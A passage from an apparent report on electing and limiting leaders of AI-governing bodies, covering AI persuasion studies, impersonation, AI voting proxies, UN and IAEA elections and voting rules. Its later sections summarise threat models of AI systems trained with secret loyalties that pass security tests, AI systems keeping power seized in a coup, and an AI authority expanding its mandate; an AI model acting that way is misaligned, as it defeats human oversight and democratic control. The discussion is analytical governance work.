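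The 668,872 volunteers may not represent a billion users. A larger quorum would not have solved this, since even 300 million volunteers could differ from the people who stayed away. A random sample would have been more informative. If 1,000 users chosen at random had all answered, the result would usually have been within about three percentage points of what all users wanted. Facebook's owner now uses a similar method in its Community Forums on AI, though only for advice.

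ICANN and Facebook both had the power to abolish the votes they had created, and did so within four years. An AI company that promises the public a vote on its models could do the same unless it writes the promise into a contract or charter that it can't change alone. That document could require the voters' consent to end the votes, with a quorum low enough for actual turnout to meet.

### Facts that only developers have

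People voting on whether to release an AI model can't try it first, whereas people voting on ICANN's directors could use the internet and judge how well it worked. The company that trained the model knows the most about what it can do, usually wants a particular outcome, and can choose which test results to publish and when. A candidate for chair who wants to challenge the current chair's safety record may have even less information.

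A body can require disclosure before a vote. For example, voting on whether to release a model might open only after outside testers have used it for 30 days and published their results. If the developer refuses them access, the release might fail automatically. All candidates for office could get the same confidential briefings as the incumbent.

Some results are too dangerous to publish, such as details of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A small panel with security clearance could read them and tell the voters what it concluded. The voters would then depend on the panel, so members of the governing body with different views should choose it, and the panel should publish how its own members voted.

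### Can AI persuade the voters?

The technology that the body governs can also influence the campaign. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people talked to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. These methods worked mainly by getting the model to make more factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate.

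Other experiments have tested whether AI can change people's support for candidates or their political behaviour. Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to an AI model before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions.

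Models now compare well with skilled people at persuasion, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found what its title states, and its experts included four world champions of competitive debating. Comparisons with campaign material are harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared conversations with four companies' models to videos of a human advocate, but each video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds. A conversation allows more time and can address the voter's own objections, whether the voter is talking to a model or a person.

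*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports the most useful experiment for judging real campaigns, and the most reassuring one. The experiment tested an assistant that slipped in arguments about a universal basic income while people used it for other things. In a separate test with 1,406 people, a single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale, which was ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

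Real voters are more like the people in the hidden test than those in the open one. Nobody pays them to listen to an argument they disagree with, and they also hear from the other side. If a conversation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to support a proposal, but only 5% of voters have that conversation, support rises by half a point, which matters only in a very close vote. If the other side uses AI too, the effects may partly cancel out.

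But a small effect on each voter can change a result when one company reaches everyone. The hidden persuasion moved opinions by about 0.05 of a point on the five-point scale, or 0.036 standard deviations. If that estimate is right, opinions follow a bell curve, and every voter uses the same assistant, it would shift a close vote by about 1.4 percentage points, which could reverse a result of 51% to 49%. When the vote is about the company that runs the assistant, the company has an obvious motive to influence it. A body could ask auditors to put the same questions about the ballot to each major assistant throughout the campaign and publish the answers.

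None of the experiments tested government delegates or company directors, who are the voters in most AI bodies. Delegates have colleagues to consult and instructions from home, so a chatbot may persuade them less than it persuades the public. But someone who needs only two more votes on a board can study two directors closely.

### Impersonation

AI can imitate candidates and officials. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary election. In a body that governs AI, a fake message from the chair might tell delegates that a vote had moved to another day. A body can reduce the risk by announcing election business in only one place and telling voters to ignore election announcements from anywhere else.

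Imitating voters could do more damage. When the US communications regulator consulted the public on internet rules in 2017, it got more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. This was before language models could write a different comment for each invented person. They could now write, in an afternoon, the 7,000 substantive comments that Facebook required to trigger a vote.

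Checking voters by post, as ICANN did, would still stop someone who had thousands of email addresses but only one home. Official identity documents are stronger proof, but a government could keep its opponents off the roll by refusing them documents. A global body could accept several kinds of proof and check a random sample of its voters in person. If it checked 300 and found no fakes, it could be about 95% sure that fakes made up less than 1% of the roll.

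### AI systems that vote for people

Some researchers want AI to vote on people's behalf, with their permission. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose an AI representative for each small investor. Most small investors own shares through funds, whose managers cast the votes. Some managers have offered investors a say, but only 2% of those eligible joined the pilot at Vanguard, one of the largest fund managers. The AI representative would learn the investor's views from interviews and questionnaires, then estimate how likely the investor would be to support each proposal.

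The fund multiplies each investor's probability of support by their share of the money and adds up the results. Suppose one investor owns 60% of a fund and has a 45% chance of supporting a proposal, while another owns 40% and has a 95% chance. Support is then 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 65%. But the fund may also round each probability to a yes or a no first. The larger investor then counts as a no, and support falls to 40%. The same opinions can therefore pass or defeat the proposal, depending on a technical setting that most investors would never hear about.

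Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that models may predict some groups' opinions less accurately than others', and that people with an AI representative may stop paying attention. They suggest that the representatives could eventually vote as people would if they had more time and knowledge. That would be very hard to check, because if a representative votes against its owner's stated opinion, the owner can't tell whether the vote reflects further reasoning or a mistake.

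The description of AI representatives as "incorruptible" is too generous for a vote about AI. The company that makes the model might gain from the result, and if millions of people used the same model, one bias could push all their votes in the same direction. AI representatives would also make a quorum meaningless. If Facebook had given each user one by default, every vote would have passed the 30% threshold, with all the ballots cast by models Facebook had trained.

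A body that allows AI representatives should count votes only from representatives that people have chosen to use, and should exclude models from any company with a stake in the vote. People should be able to see each vote cast for them and change it before the ballot closes. The body could also ask a random sample of people to vote for themselves, then compare their votes with how their representatives would have voted.

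### Changing who counts

Persuasion and impersonation are only two ways to interfere with a collective decision. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines a related case, an AI system built to follow the combined values of society. Someone who wants to control such a system can change whose values count or how the system measures or combines them, either during its design or once it is running.

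| What someone manipulates | While designing the system | Once it is running |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values count | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| How the system measures values | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| How it combines them | Draw district boundaries to suit one side | (Baum gives no example) |

A system that follows the values of everyone now alive would give a ruthless group a reason to kill its opponents, because the survivors' views would then count as the views of society. Milder ways of excluding opponents are common in elections, such as removing them from the roll or making it harder for them to vote.

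Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes the combined values in a way the person behind it prefers, which includes teaching ethics as well as genocide. Someone has to decide which kinds are acceptable, and Baum argues that the combined values can't settle this because the manipulation may already have changed them. Designers have to use a separate ethical standard or give the system values that don't depend on combining everyone's.

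The same reasoning applies to a body's roll of voters. The Japanese registration drive changed ICANN's electorate after the election had been designed, while the later plan to let only domain owners vote would have changed it through the election's rules. Neither was necessarily wrong, but a vote among the resulting members couldn't have shown whether the membership was fair. A body can limit the problem by fixing its roll before anyone knows what the next important question will be, and by letting an outside court hear complaints from people it has left out. It also has to settle early whether an AI system can ever vote, because if one could, anyone with enough computers could create a majority by copying it.

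### When the conditions are missing

A new body may need leaders before it can hold a proper election. It can appoint them for a fixed first term, let a smaller group elect them, or choose them by lot.

Appointing the first leaders is the quickest option, but they may be slow to leave. ICANN began with an appointed board and said that it aimed to replace every member as soon as possible. Heise's *ICANN* quotes this promise and finds that what followed was far from it. Jun Murai, one of the original directors, was still on the board in March 2002 and voted for the resolutions against further online elections. The board faced no firm penalty for breaking the promise. A founding agreement could end every appointment on a fixed date and forbid the board to extend it. If no election had taken place by then, an outside institution could choose replacements, so the first leaders could not stay in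 office by delaying the election.

Election by a small council suits a governing body that lacks a reliable public roll but can identify a set of organisations or representatives. In 1999, ICANN's board planned to have users elect a council that would choose the directors, but it switched to direct elections after campaigners objected. A council has time to question candidates, and its members can't be fake. But it is much easier to bribe or pressure 20 council members than 34,000 voters, and if the sitting leaders pick the organisations, they in effect pick their own successors.

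Selection by lot makes registration drives less rewarding and leaves fewer identities to check. Fulay and colleagues describe a plan for assemblies of about 150 randomly chosen investors, who would set guidelines for how a fund should vote. A similar assembly could choose an AI body's first directors and then disband. If a fifth of the names on a roll were fake, staff would need to draw and check about 190 names to find 150 real people, while ICANN would have had to check 158,593 names.

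A lottery still needs a fair list to draw from. Japan had about a quarter of ICANN's registrations, so a simple draw from them would have given it nearly 40 of 150 seats. The body could fix each region's number of seats beforehand, or draw from national population registers where governments allow it. Many people it invites will also decline, and those who accept may have stronger opinions or more free time than the rest. Paying participants and covering their childcare would help.

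The best choice depends on which condition is missing. A lottery or a smaller electorate can work around an unreliable voter roll, but neither helps if developers are hiding the facts. If they are, the first leaders should probably be appointed for a short term and given the legal power to inspect models, so that voters have evidence to judge by in the first election. If the sponsor won't promise to accept results it dislikes, none of these three options will make the leaders independent, and the body should describe its votes as advisory until the sponsor makes that promise.

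## Electing the leader

A body that elects a leader has to decide what job the leader will do. A chair runs the meetings and often sets the order of votes, which can determine the result when there are three or more options. A chief executive hires staff, spends the budget and acts between meetings. A chair needs the trust of all sides more than technical skill. A chief executive may have to halt a training run in the middle of the night, so technical judgement and management experience matter more than being liked by every member.

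One person can both chair the body and hold a job that it supervises, but she would then set the agenda for her own supervisors. Two people can also share the job of chair. This lets rival groups each have someone at the top, but the chairs may disagree when a decision is urgent. A body could let either chair order a short halt alone and require both to agree before lifting it.

Founders should define a leader's powers and duties before they know who the candidates are. The World AI Cooperation Organization will have a Chairperson of its Council, but Magliveras notes that its founding agreement gives no details of the post's authority or functions. The Council's rules of procedure will presumably supply them. If the Council elects a chair before it writes these rules, the chair will preside over the debate about her own powers.

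### Election or appointment?

A common objection to electing leaders is that voters choose the most popular candidate rather than the most competent. Some evidence supports this. In *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (2013), the economist Alexander Whalley compared Californian cities that elect their treasurers with cities that appoint them. He estimated that appointed treasurers reduced a city's borrowing costs by 13% to 23%. But a treasurer's work is technical and few voters follow it, so this is one of the offices where appointment is most likely to work better than election.

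In *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that American states that elect their utility regulators tend to have lower electricity prices. They argue that people who elect a regulator vote on utility regulation alone, whereas an appointed regulator answers to a governor whom voters chose mainly for other reasons, which leaves the industry more room to influence policy. Low prices don't prove that regulation is good, because they can discourage investment. But AI companies could gain similar influence over an appointed leader. An expert appointee might run a safety team well and still be too lenient with the companies it inspects.

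Defenders of elections also reply that appointment hides the politics without removing it. The World Bank has always had an American president and the International Monetary Fund a European managing director, under an old understanding between the United States and Europe. Yet both institutions describe the selection as open and based on merit.

ICANN's worldwide election in 2000 gives some support to each side. A registration drive by employers helped elect the Asia-Pacific director, while North American users chose an engineer who knew the internet well and was willing to question management.

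Election by a council is probably the best choice for most bodies that govern AI, because council members have time to question the candidates. But members can also trade the post for favours, so they should have to publish the reasons for their votes. Direct election is better suited to choosing council members than the chief executive, and appointment by one person makes most sense for short terms.

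### Qualifications and conflicts of interest

The qualifications required of candidates can decide an election. If a chief executive must have spent ten years building advanced AI models, nearly everyone eligible will have worked for one of a few companies. If the rules exclude anyone who has worked for those companies, the body can't elect many of the people who understand the models best. A reasonable compromise is to let former employees run but require them to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their old employer for some years.

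The UN's scientific panel on AI relies mainly on disclosure to manage conflicts of interest. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to declare any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and to keep the declaration up to date if appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. The resolution doesn't bar employees of AI companies or specify what happens once a member declares a conflict.

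Ukraine complained that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a large state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records the complaint and the vote of 117 to 2 to appoint the panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Ukraine and Tunisia abstained.

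The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose one expert without opposing the other 39. A body can avoid this by holding a separate vote on any candidate whom, say, five members object to.

### Who chose the UN panel?

The Secretary-General recommended the 40 members after an open call. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel reports over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, or about 65 for each place. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, the UN's telecommunication union, its office for digital technologies and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. The Assembly had the final vote, but the real choice came earlier, when the Secretary-General and his staff settled on the only option it would be given.

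The United States objected to the panel itself, calling it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said it would not give up authority over AI to international bodies. It also complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, according to the Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The second complaint is easier to fix, because the Secretary-General could publish a shortlist of perhaps 80 people, with reasons for each final choice, though some applicants might not want their rejection made public.

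On 3 March 2026 the panel's members elected two co-chairs from among themselves: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and allows up to three vice-chairs.

The panel's independence is still in dispute. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), by a former negotiator for the developing countries, explains that those countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any such government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that technology companies should be kept at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

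The negotiators also wanted to limit the influence of the UN's own staff. According to the same article, member states didn't want the UN's digital technologies office to run the panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies. The UN's FAQ says this office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. It also says the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and the UN doesn't review or approve the findings.

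Funding is another concern. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* lists the funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but criticises the panel's report for not giving amounts. It also finds no clear account of how the panel settles its text when members disagree. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies that the panel assesses.

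None of this shows that anyone changed a finding. But the critics would have less to complain about if the panel had published rules on funding, withdrawal from discussions and dissent before its first report. On the day of the appointments, Britain had asked the panel to agree on its working procedures and publish them.

### Appointed and elected chairs

The President of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created. Each meeting has a new pair, again with one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first pair came from El Salvador and Estonia. For the May 2027 meeting, the President named the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis in a letter of 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

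| Post | Who chooses | Geographical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs of the UN scientific panel | The panel's 40 members | One from a developed and one from a developing country |
| Co-chairs of the Global Dialogue | The President of the General Assembly | The same |
| Chairperson of the World AI Cooperation Organization's Council | The Council's annual plenary session | "Due regard to equitable geographical distribution" |

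Appointment is sensible for a post that lasts one meeting, since an election could take longer than the job. But states might reasonably want to vote on the 2027 co-chairs, who will have more influence than the first pair. Co-chairs choose the main topics and write the summary, and the 2027 pair must lead talks between governments on priorities for AI governance. Those talks will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy, during which the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

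The World AI Cooperation Organization's geographical rule is harder to apply. A single chair can't come from several regions at once, so the rule can only mean rotating the chair among regions over time. If the Council wants rotation, it should fix the order of regions in advance. Otherwise each region can argue that its turn has come, and the phrase "due regard" gives no way to settle the dispute.

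### Nominations and hearings

Anyone could apply to join the UN panel, while only states can nominate a candidate for Secretary-General. An open call finds people whom governments would overlook, but it gives great power to whoever screens the applications, which numbered 2,600 for the UN panel. Nomination by states produces a short list and gives each candidate at least one political supporter. But it can keep out a qualified person who has criticised her own government, unless another state nominates her. An AI body could accept nominations from governments as well as from, say, any 50 recognised researchers or ten civil society groups.

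Candidates for UN Secretary-General must provide a vision statement, a curriculum vitae and details of how they finance their campaigns, and they answer questions in webcast hearings (United Nations, *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*). The 2026 hearings began on 21 April with four candidates (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). By the end of July there were seven (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Selection Process for Next UN Chief Begins*, 2026).

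Late candidates can break a deadlock, but they avoid months of public questions. A body should let them enter only if they have their own hearing before the next ballot.

Hearings are more useful if every candidate gets the same difficult questions. Members could ask each candidate what test result would make her order a halt, and what she would do if the largest contributor ignored the order. They could also use her answers to hold her accountable later.

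### The atomic agency's election of 2009

The International Atomic Energy Agency's choice of a Director General in 2009 shows how a two-thirds rule works in a close contest. A candidate needed two-thirds of the votes cast in a secret ballot of the agency's 35-member board, which was 24 if everyone voted and 23 if one member abstained. Western countries, which held a majority on the board, generally supported Yukiya Amano of Japan over Abdul Samad Minty of South Africa, according to PBS (2009).

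| Date | Ballot | Amano | Minty | Others | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | First | 21 | 14 | – | 24 |
| 26 March | Second and third | 20 | 15 | – | 24 |
| 27 March | Fourth | 23 | 12 | – | 24 |
| 27 March | Yes or no to Amano | 22 yes | – | 1 abstention | 23 |
| 27 March | Yes or no to Minty | – | 15 yes | 1 abstention | 23 |
| 9 June | Informal poll of five candidates | 20 | 11 | Echávarri 4 | – |
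| 2 July | First | 20 | 10 | Echávarri 5 | 24 |
| 2 July | Second, third and fourth | 23 | 12 | – | 24 |
| 2 July | Choice of leading candidate | 23 | 12 | – | 18 |
| 2 July | Yes or no to Amano | 23 yes, 11 no | – | 1 abstention | 23 |

The first day's figures come from the UN Audiovisual Library's *IAEA / ELECTIONS* (2009), and the second day's from Dalton's *IAEA Invites New Candidates For Post Of Director-General* (2009). Amano twice came within one vote of winning on the second day. The board then reopened nominations, and Spain, Belgium and Slovenia each put forward a candidate. The IAEA (2009) reported that the Belgian and Slovene candidates got no votes in the informal poll in June. Neither was a candidate in July.

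World Nuclear News' *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership* (2009) reports that on the last day of voting, the board eliminated Luis Echávarri of Spain after the first ballot, then held three more that all ended 23 to 12 for Amano over Minty. A leaked American cable, US Mission UNVIE Vienna's *IAEA/DG RACE* (2009), adds that a simple majority then chose Amano as the "leading candidate" so that the board could vote on him alone. One member who had supported Minty abstained, which made 23 votes enough to elect Amano.

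The yes-or-no ballot let that member end the contest without voting for Amano. Repeating the same ballot had achieved nothing, because nobody had a new reason to change their vote. But a yes-or-no ballot had failed in March, when Amano's support fell from 23 votes to 22.

Under a simple majority rule, Amano would have won on the first ballot in March. The two-thirds rule delayed the result by more than three months, during which he gained two votes and an abstention. The delay may still have been worthwhile. Japan's ambassador argued that Amano could not have won without some support from developing countries, and an inspector chosen only by Western states might have had less authority elsewhere. But if the rule had required two-thirds of all 35 members, Amano would have lost every ballot.

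Echávarri's elimination almost certainly made no difference. Amano was the first choice of 20 members, more than half, so he would have beaten any rival in a direct vote if those members voted sincerely. The American diplomats believed that Spain and Russia then switched to Minty just to block Amano, but the ballot was secret, so this was a guess.

The delay did little harm because the board had started eight months before the outgoing Director General's term ended. It had no such lead time in 2019, when Amano died in office. Within days it named Cornel Feruta, a senior official at the agency, as acting head, and he then stood for the permanent post. In October the board chose Rafael Grossi of Argentina with 24 of the 35 votes, the minimum he needed. Feruta got 10 and a third candidate got one. Although Feruta lost, a caretaker who is also a candidate can use the office to campaign, so it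 would be safer to bar caretakers from standing.

### Breaking a deadlock

The World Health Organization prevents deadlock by lowering the threshold for winning as the voting goes on. Its 34-member Executive Board interviews candidates and sends up to three names to the World Health Assembly, where every member state has a vote. A candidate first needs two-thirds of those voting. If none of three candidates gets that, the one with the fewest votes drops out. If neither of the last two reaches two-thirds, a majority of all member states is enough. If neither gets that, more than half of the votes cast is enough.

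In the World Health Organization's 2017 election for Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus of Ethiopia led the first ballot with 95 votes, against 52 for David Nabarro of Britain and 38 for Sania Nishtar of Pakistan. He beat Nabarro by 121 to 62 in the second ballot, one vote short of the required two-thirds. The third ballot required only an absolute majority, and he won it by 133 to 50. Some members evidently switched to the likely winner once they knew they could no longer block him.

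If the required majority falls after repeated ballots, a candidate whose bare majority holds together can refuse every compromise and wait until it is enough to win. The Catholic Church recognised this problem in its own elections. *Majority Decision* recounts that Pope John Paul II allowed a simple majority to choose a pope after 33 unsuccessful ballots, and that Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds rule in 2007.

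Keeping the requirement fixed can be worse, as happened in Moldova, where electing a president took three-fifths of parliament. In 2009 the Communists had 60 of the 101 seats, one short of what they needed, and their opponents refused them the last vote. The Communists lost their majority in the parliamentary election that followed, then blocked the other side's candidate in the same way. Parliament elected a president in March 2012, almost three years after the first attempt. The threat of dissolution was supposed to make the parties compromise, but it made a party that expected to gain seats less willing to do so.

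ITER's unanimity rule for choosing a Director-General has never caused a deadlock like Moldova's, partly because the seven members negotiate the post together with other decisions. When they chose France over Japan as the reactor's site in 2005, the deal included European support for a Japanese Director-General. After Bernard Bigot, a later Director-General, died in May 2022, the members agreed on a successor within about four months. Unanimity is workable when seven members have already spent billions on a shared machine and would all suffer from a long vacancy. In an AI body, a member that wanted less regulation might welcome a vacancy.

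The rule on what happens during a vacancy affects how hard members try to fill it. If the old leader stays on, her supporters can keep her in office by prolonging a deadlock over her successor. If nobody takes charge, the body's opponents can use the same deadlock to keep it leaderless. Naming a caretaker with limited powers in advance gives both groups less to gain from delay. In a body that governs AI, the caretaker should still be able to order an emergency halt, because a model could behave dangerously before a new leader is elected.

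### The Secretary-General and the veto

António Guterres's term as UN Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, and on 5 December the Security Council still hadn't agreed on a successor. The UN Charter has no provision for a vacancy, and no earlier Secretary-General has left without a replacement, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

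The UN Security Council recommends one candidate for Secretary-General, and the General Assembly appoints that person. A recommendation needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Before the formal vote, the Council holds secret straw polls in which each member can "encourage" or "discourage" a candidate or express no opinion. In some polls the five permanent members use red ballots, so everyone can see how many of them object, but not which ones.

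Guterres needed six polls in 2016. On 30 November 2026 the tenth poll of the current contest also failed to produce a winner, and ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gave the results for four of the eight candidates:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members who discourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
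| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan's 11 votes exceed the Council's minimum of nine and would also meet a two-thirds rule, but she would need two permanent members to drop their opposition. Nusseibeh, who entered late, is closer to winning in one respect, because only one permanent member discourages her. If that member became a supporter, she would have nine votes and no veto. A straw poll isn't a formal vote, though, and a member may discourage a candidate early on just to improve its bargaining position.

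UN members also disagree about what qualifies someone to be Secretary-General. The post rotates between regions by informal custom, which favours Latin America and the Caribbean this time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* (2026). Many states also want the first woman in the post, and five of the eight candidates are women. Massoud (2026) reports in *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit* that an American envoy argued in October for choosing on merit instead of rotation or gender.

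Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, called the process irrational but suggested that it may be necessary to get a leader to whom the great powers will listen. This is the best argument for giving them a veto, but Guterres's record weakens it. He went through the same process, and his critics say that he has since fallen out with both Washington and Moscow. *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Guterres blames the present deadlock on divisions between the major powers, which have left the Council "paralysed".

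If the deadlock lasts into January, the Council might name an acting head or the Assembly might extend Guterres's term, but the legal basis for either is uncertain. A former UN official told Reuters that basic operations would continue, but that nobody could make senior appointments or deal with the budget.

The Secretary-General recommends the members of the scientific panel on AI. Their terms end in February 2029, so the next Secretary-General will probably propose their successors if the Assembly keeps the panel. The United States could not block the panel in the Assembly, where it had one vote of 193, but it can veto any candidate for Secretary-General in the Security Council.

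A body that needs the leading AI states may have to give them some power to reject candidates for leader, but that power doesn't have to be unlimited. Each of these states could reject one candidate per election, so it would have to save its rejection for the person it feared most. With eight candidates and five leading states, at least three candidates would remain, and the other members could choose among them.

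The Assembly has never refused the Council's choice, so its confirmation has been a formality. Members see only one name, a few weeks before the post falls vacant, and can hardly say no. At the World Health Organization, a smaller board screens the candidates and sends up to three names to the full membership, which gives members a real decision.

### A ballot for a small council

Suppose a council of 15 is choosing between three candidates, A, B and C:

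- 6 members prefer A, then B, then C.
- 5 members prefer C, then B, then A.
- 4 members prefer B, then A, then C.

If the council eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, as the atomic agency did, B drops out and A beats C by 10 to 5. That gives A a two-thirds majority, although nine of the 15 members prefer B to A. A Condorcet count elects B, who beats A by 9 to 6 and C by 10 to 5. The Condorcet method suits the election of a chair, who needs to be acceptable to as many members as possible.

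Ranked ballots can endanger secrecy in a small group. Eight candidates can be ranked in 40,320 different orders, so someone who has bought a vote could tell the member to put the last few names in an unusual order and then look for that ballot. With three candidates there are only six orders, so a ballot is harder to trace. The council should therefore shorten the list of candidates before the vote, and the person who counts the votes should publish only the totals for each pair of candidates.

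For a chief executive with real power over AI developers, the whole procedure might run as follows:

1. Six months before the term ends, the council holds hearings and uses approval voting to reduce the field to three.
2. Members rank the three in a secret ballot, and a Condorcet count picks one.
3. That candidate needs 10 of the 15 votes in a yes-or-no ballot.
4. If the candidate falls short, the council reopens nominations for 30 days and repeats the earlier steps, and 8 votes are then enough.
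5. If nobody has 8 votes when the term ends, a caretaker takes over and the council votes again every month.

A bare majority could still wait for the required number of votes to fall, but it would have to stay united for more than a month, even as new candidates came forward. For a chair who only runs the meetings, the council could require 8 votes from the start, because a long contest would do more harm than a slightly divisive chair.

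Ties are common in small councils. If one of the 15 members is absent and the other 14 are each equally likely to support either of two candidates, they will split 7 to 7 about 21% of the time. Giving the outgoing chair a casting vote is a poor solution, since the chair may be a candidate or have a favourite. Most bodies reject a tied proposal, but rejecting both candidates would leave the post empty. According to *Majority Decision*, European parliaments usually let tied proposals fail but draw lots when they elect a presiding officer.

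If the vote is tied, the council should vote again after a day's discussion, in case someone changes their mind, and draw lots if the tie remains. A lottery favours neither side, and nobody can gain by arranging a tie unless they would otherwise lose. If the Condorcet count ends in a cycle, the candidate with the narrowest defeat should go forward, with a lottery if the defeats are equal. Someone with no stake in the result should draw the lots in front of all the members.

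## Limiting and removing an elected leader

An election decides who holds a post but doesn't determine how much power it should have. A leader who won by drawing lots has the same powers as one who won every vote. Either leader will also face questions that nobody raised during the campaign, and her successor may be worse. The powers therefore have to suit the worst person likely to win as well as the current leader.

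Leaders who exceed their powers have usually needed other people's help. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers carried out their orders slowly, and 190 of the 300 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave way about six hours after his announcement. AI systems trained to obey him might have carried out the same orders without hesitating.

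### Staying in office with less help

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this protection. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy. They describe three routes:

- Open loyalty: a head of government or a general replaces staff with AI systems that obey only her, so no subordinate is left to refuse.
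- Secret loyalty: the people who build an AI system train it to serve them. It passes its security tests, and an army or a ministry installs it without knowing.
- Exclusive access: a few officials keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design until nobody can stop them.

Their remedies include rules against such uses, audits for hidden loyalties, several suppliers for important government systems, and wider access to the best models.

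The argument is easiest to doubt where it depends on physical force. AI agents can do much office work and programming, but people still do most of the work of soldiers, police officers and electricians. A leader who replaced her officials with software would still need human guards, but she might not need many if her opponents couldn't organise.

Rivals with their own AI could also resist, unless the plotters' models were far ahead. This is why Davidson and his co-authors favour wider access, but a model that can help design weapons is also dangerous when many people can use it. "Intelsat for AGI" proposes the opposite, giving one project a monopoly so that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought lists concentration of power among the main doubts about the plan.

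AI models might refuse to help with a coup. Developers can train a model to put the law above its user's orders, but whoever controls the training can reverse that. A plotter would also have to trust AI systems to carry out the coup, and those systems might keep the power they seized. That risk should discourage careful plotters, but it also makes a coup by a reckless one more dangerous.

Past coups are little help in estimating how likely the leader of a body that governs AI is to abuse power. Most of these bodies have no army, so their leaders are more likely to abuse power in smaller ways. For example, a chief executive with private access to the best models could use them to predict how each member will vote, work out how to pressure the undecided ones, and win another term.

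### Terms and powers

A fixed term gives members a date on which they can replace a leader without proving she did anything wrong. If she can serve again, she has a reason to please whoever decides on her renewal, including governments whose companies she inspects. A single term of six or seven years removes that motive, but members have to wait longer to replace a poor leader.

Term limits are weak if the leader controls the people who can change the limits. In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency. A body can adopt a strict amendment rule and also provide that any extension applies only to future leaders, so the current leader gains nothing from the change.

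The founding agreement can limit a leader's power during her term by listing the decisions she may take alone and leaving everything else to the council. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, describes how a narrow mandate could grow if an AI system far more capable than people held it. Members might give the system new subjects because it had handled the old ones well. It might exceed its powers in a crisis and get approval afterwards. Vague boundaries between subjects could also let its mandate grow. The same could happen with a human leader whose AI systems made her look unusually competent.

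National parliaments in the European Union have a modest defence against this kind of growth. If parliaments with a third of the allotted votes object within eight weeks that a draft law covers a matter the EU should leave to its members, the European Commission must review the draft. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike and other collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments. Rost points out that the Commission could have gone ahead anyway. A body that governs AI could strengthen this defence by letting a third of its members refer a disputed use of power to an outside court.

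Another limit is to require two people to approve a decision. This works only if they are independent, because a deputy whom the leader appoints and can dismiss will usually approve whatever the leader wants. The council could elect the deputy separately, or let the members who opposed the leader choose the deputy. Joint approval is also slow, so it is better suited to granting access to a dangerous model than to ordering an emergency halt.

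### Emergency powers that lapse

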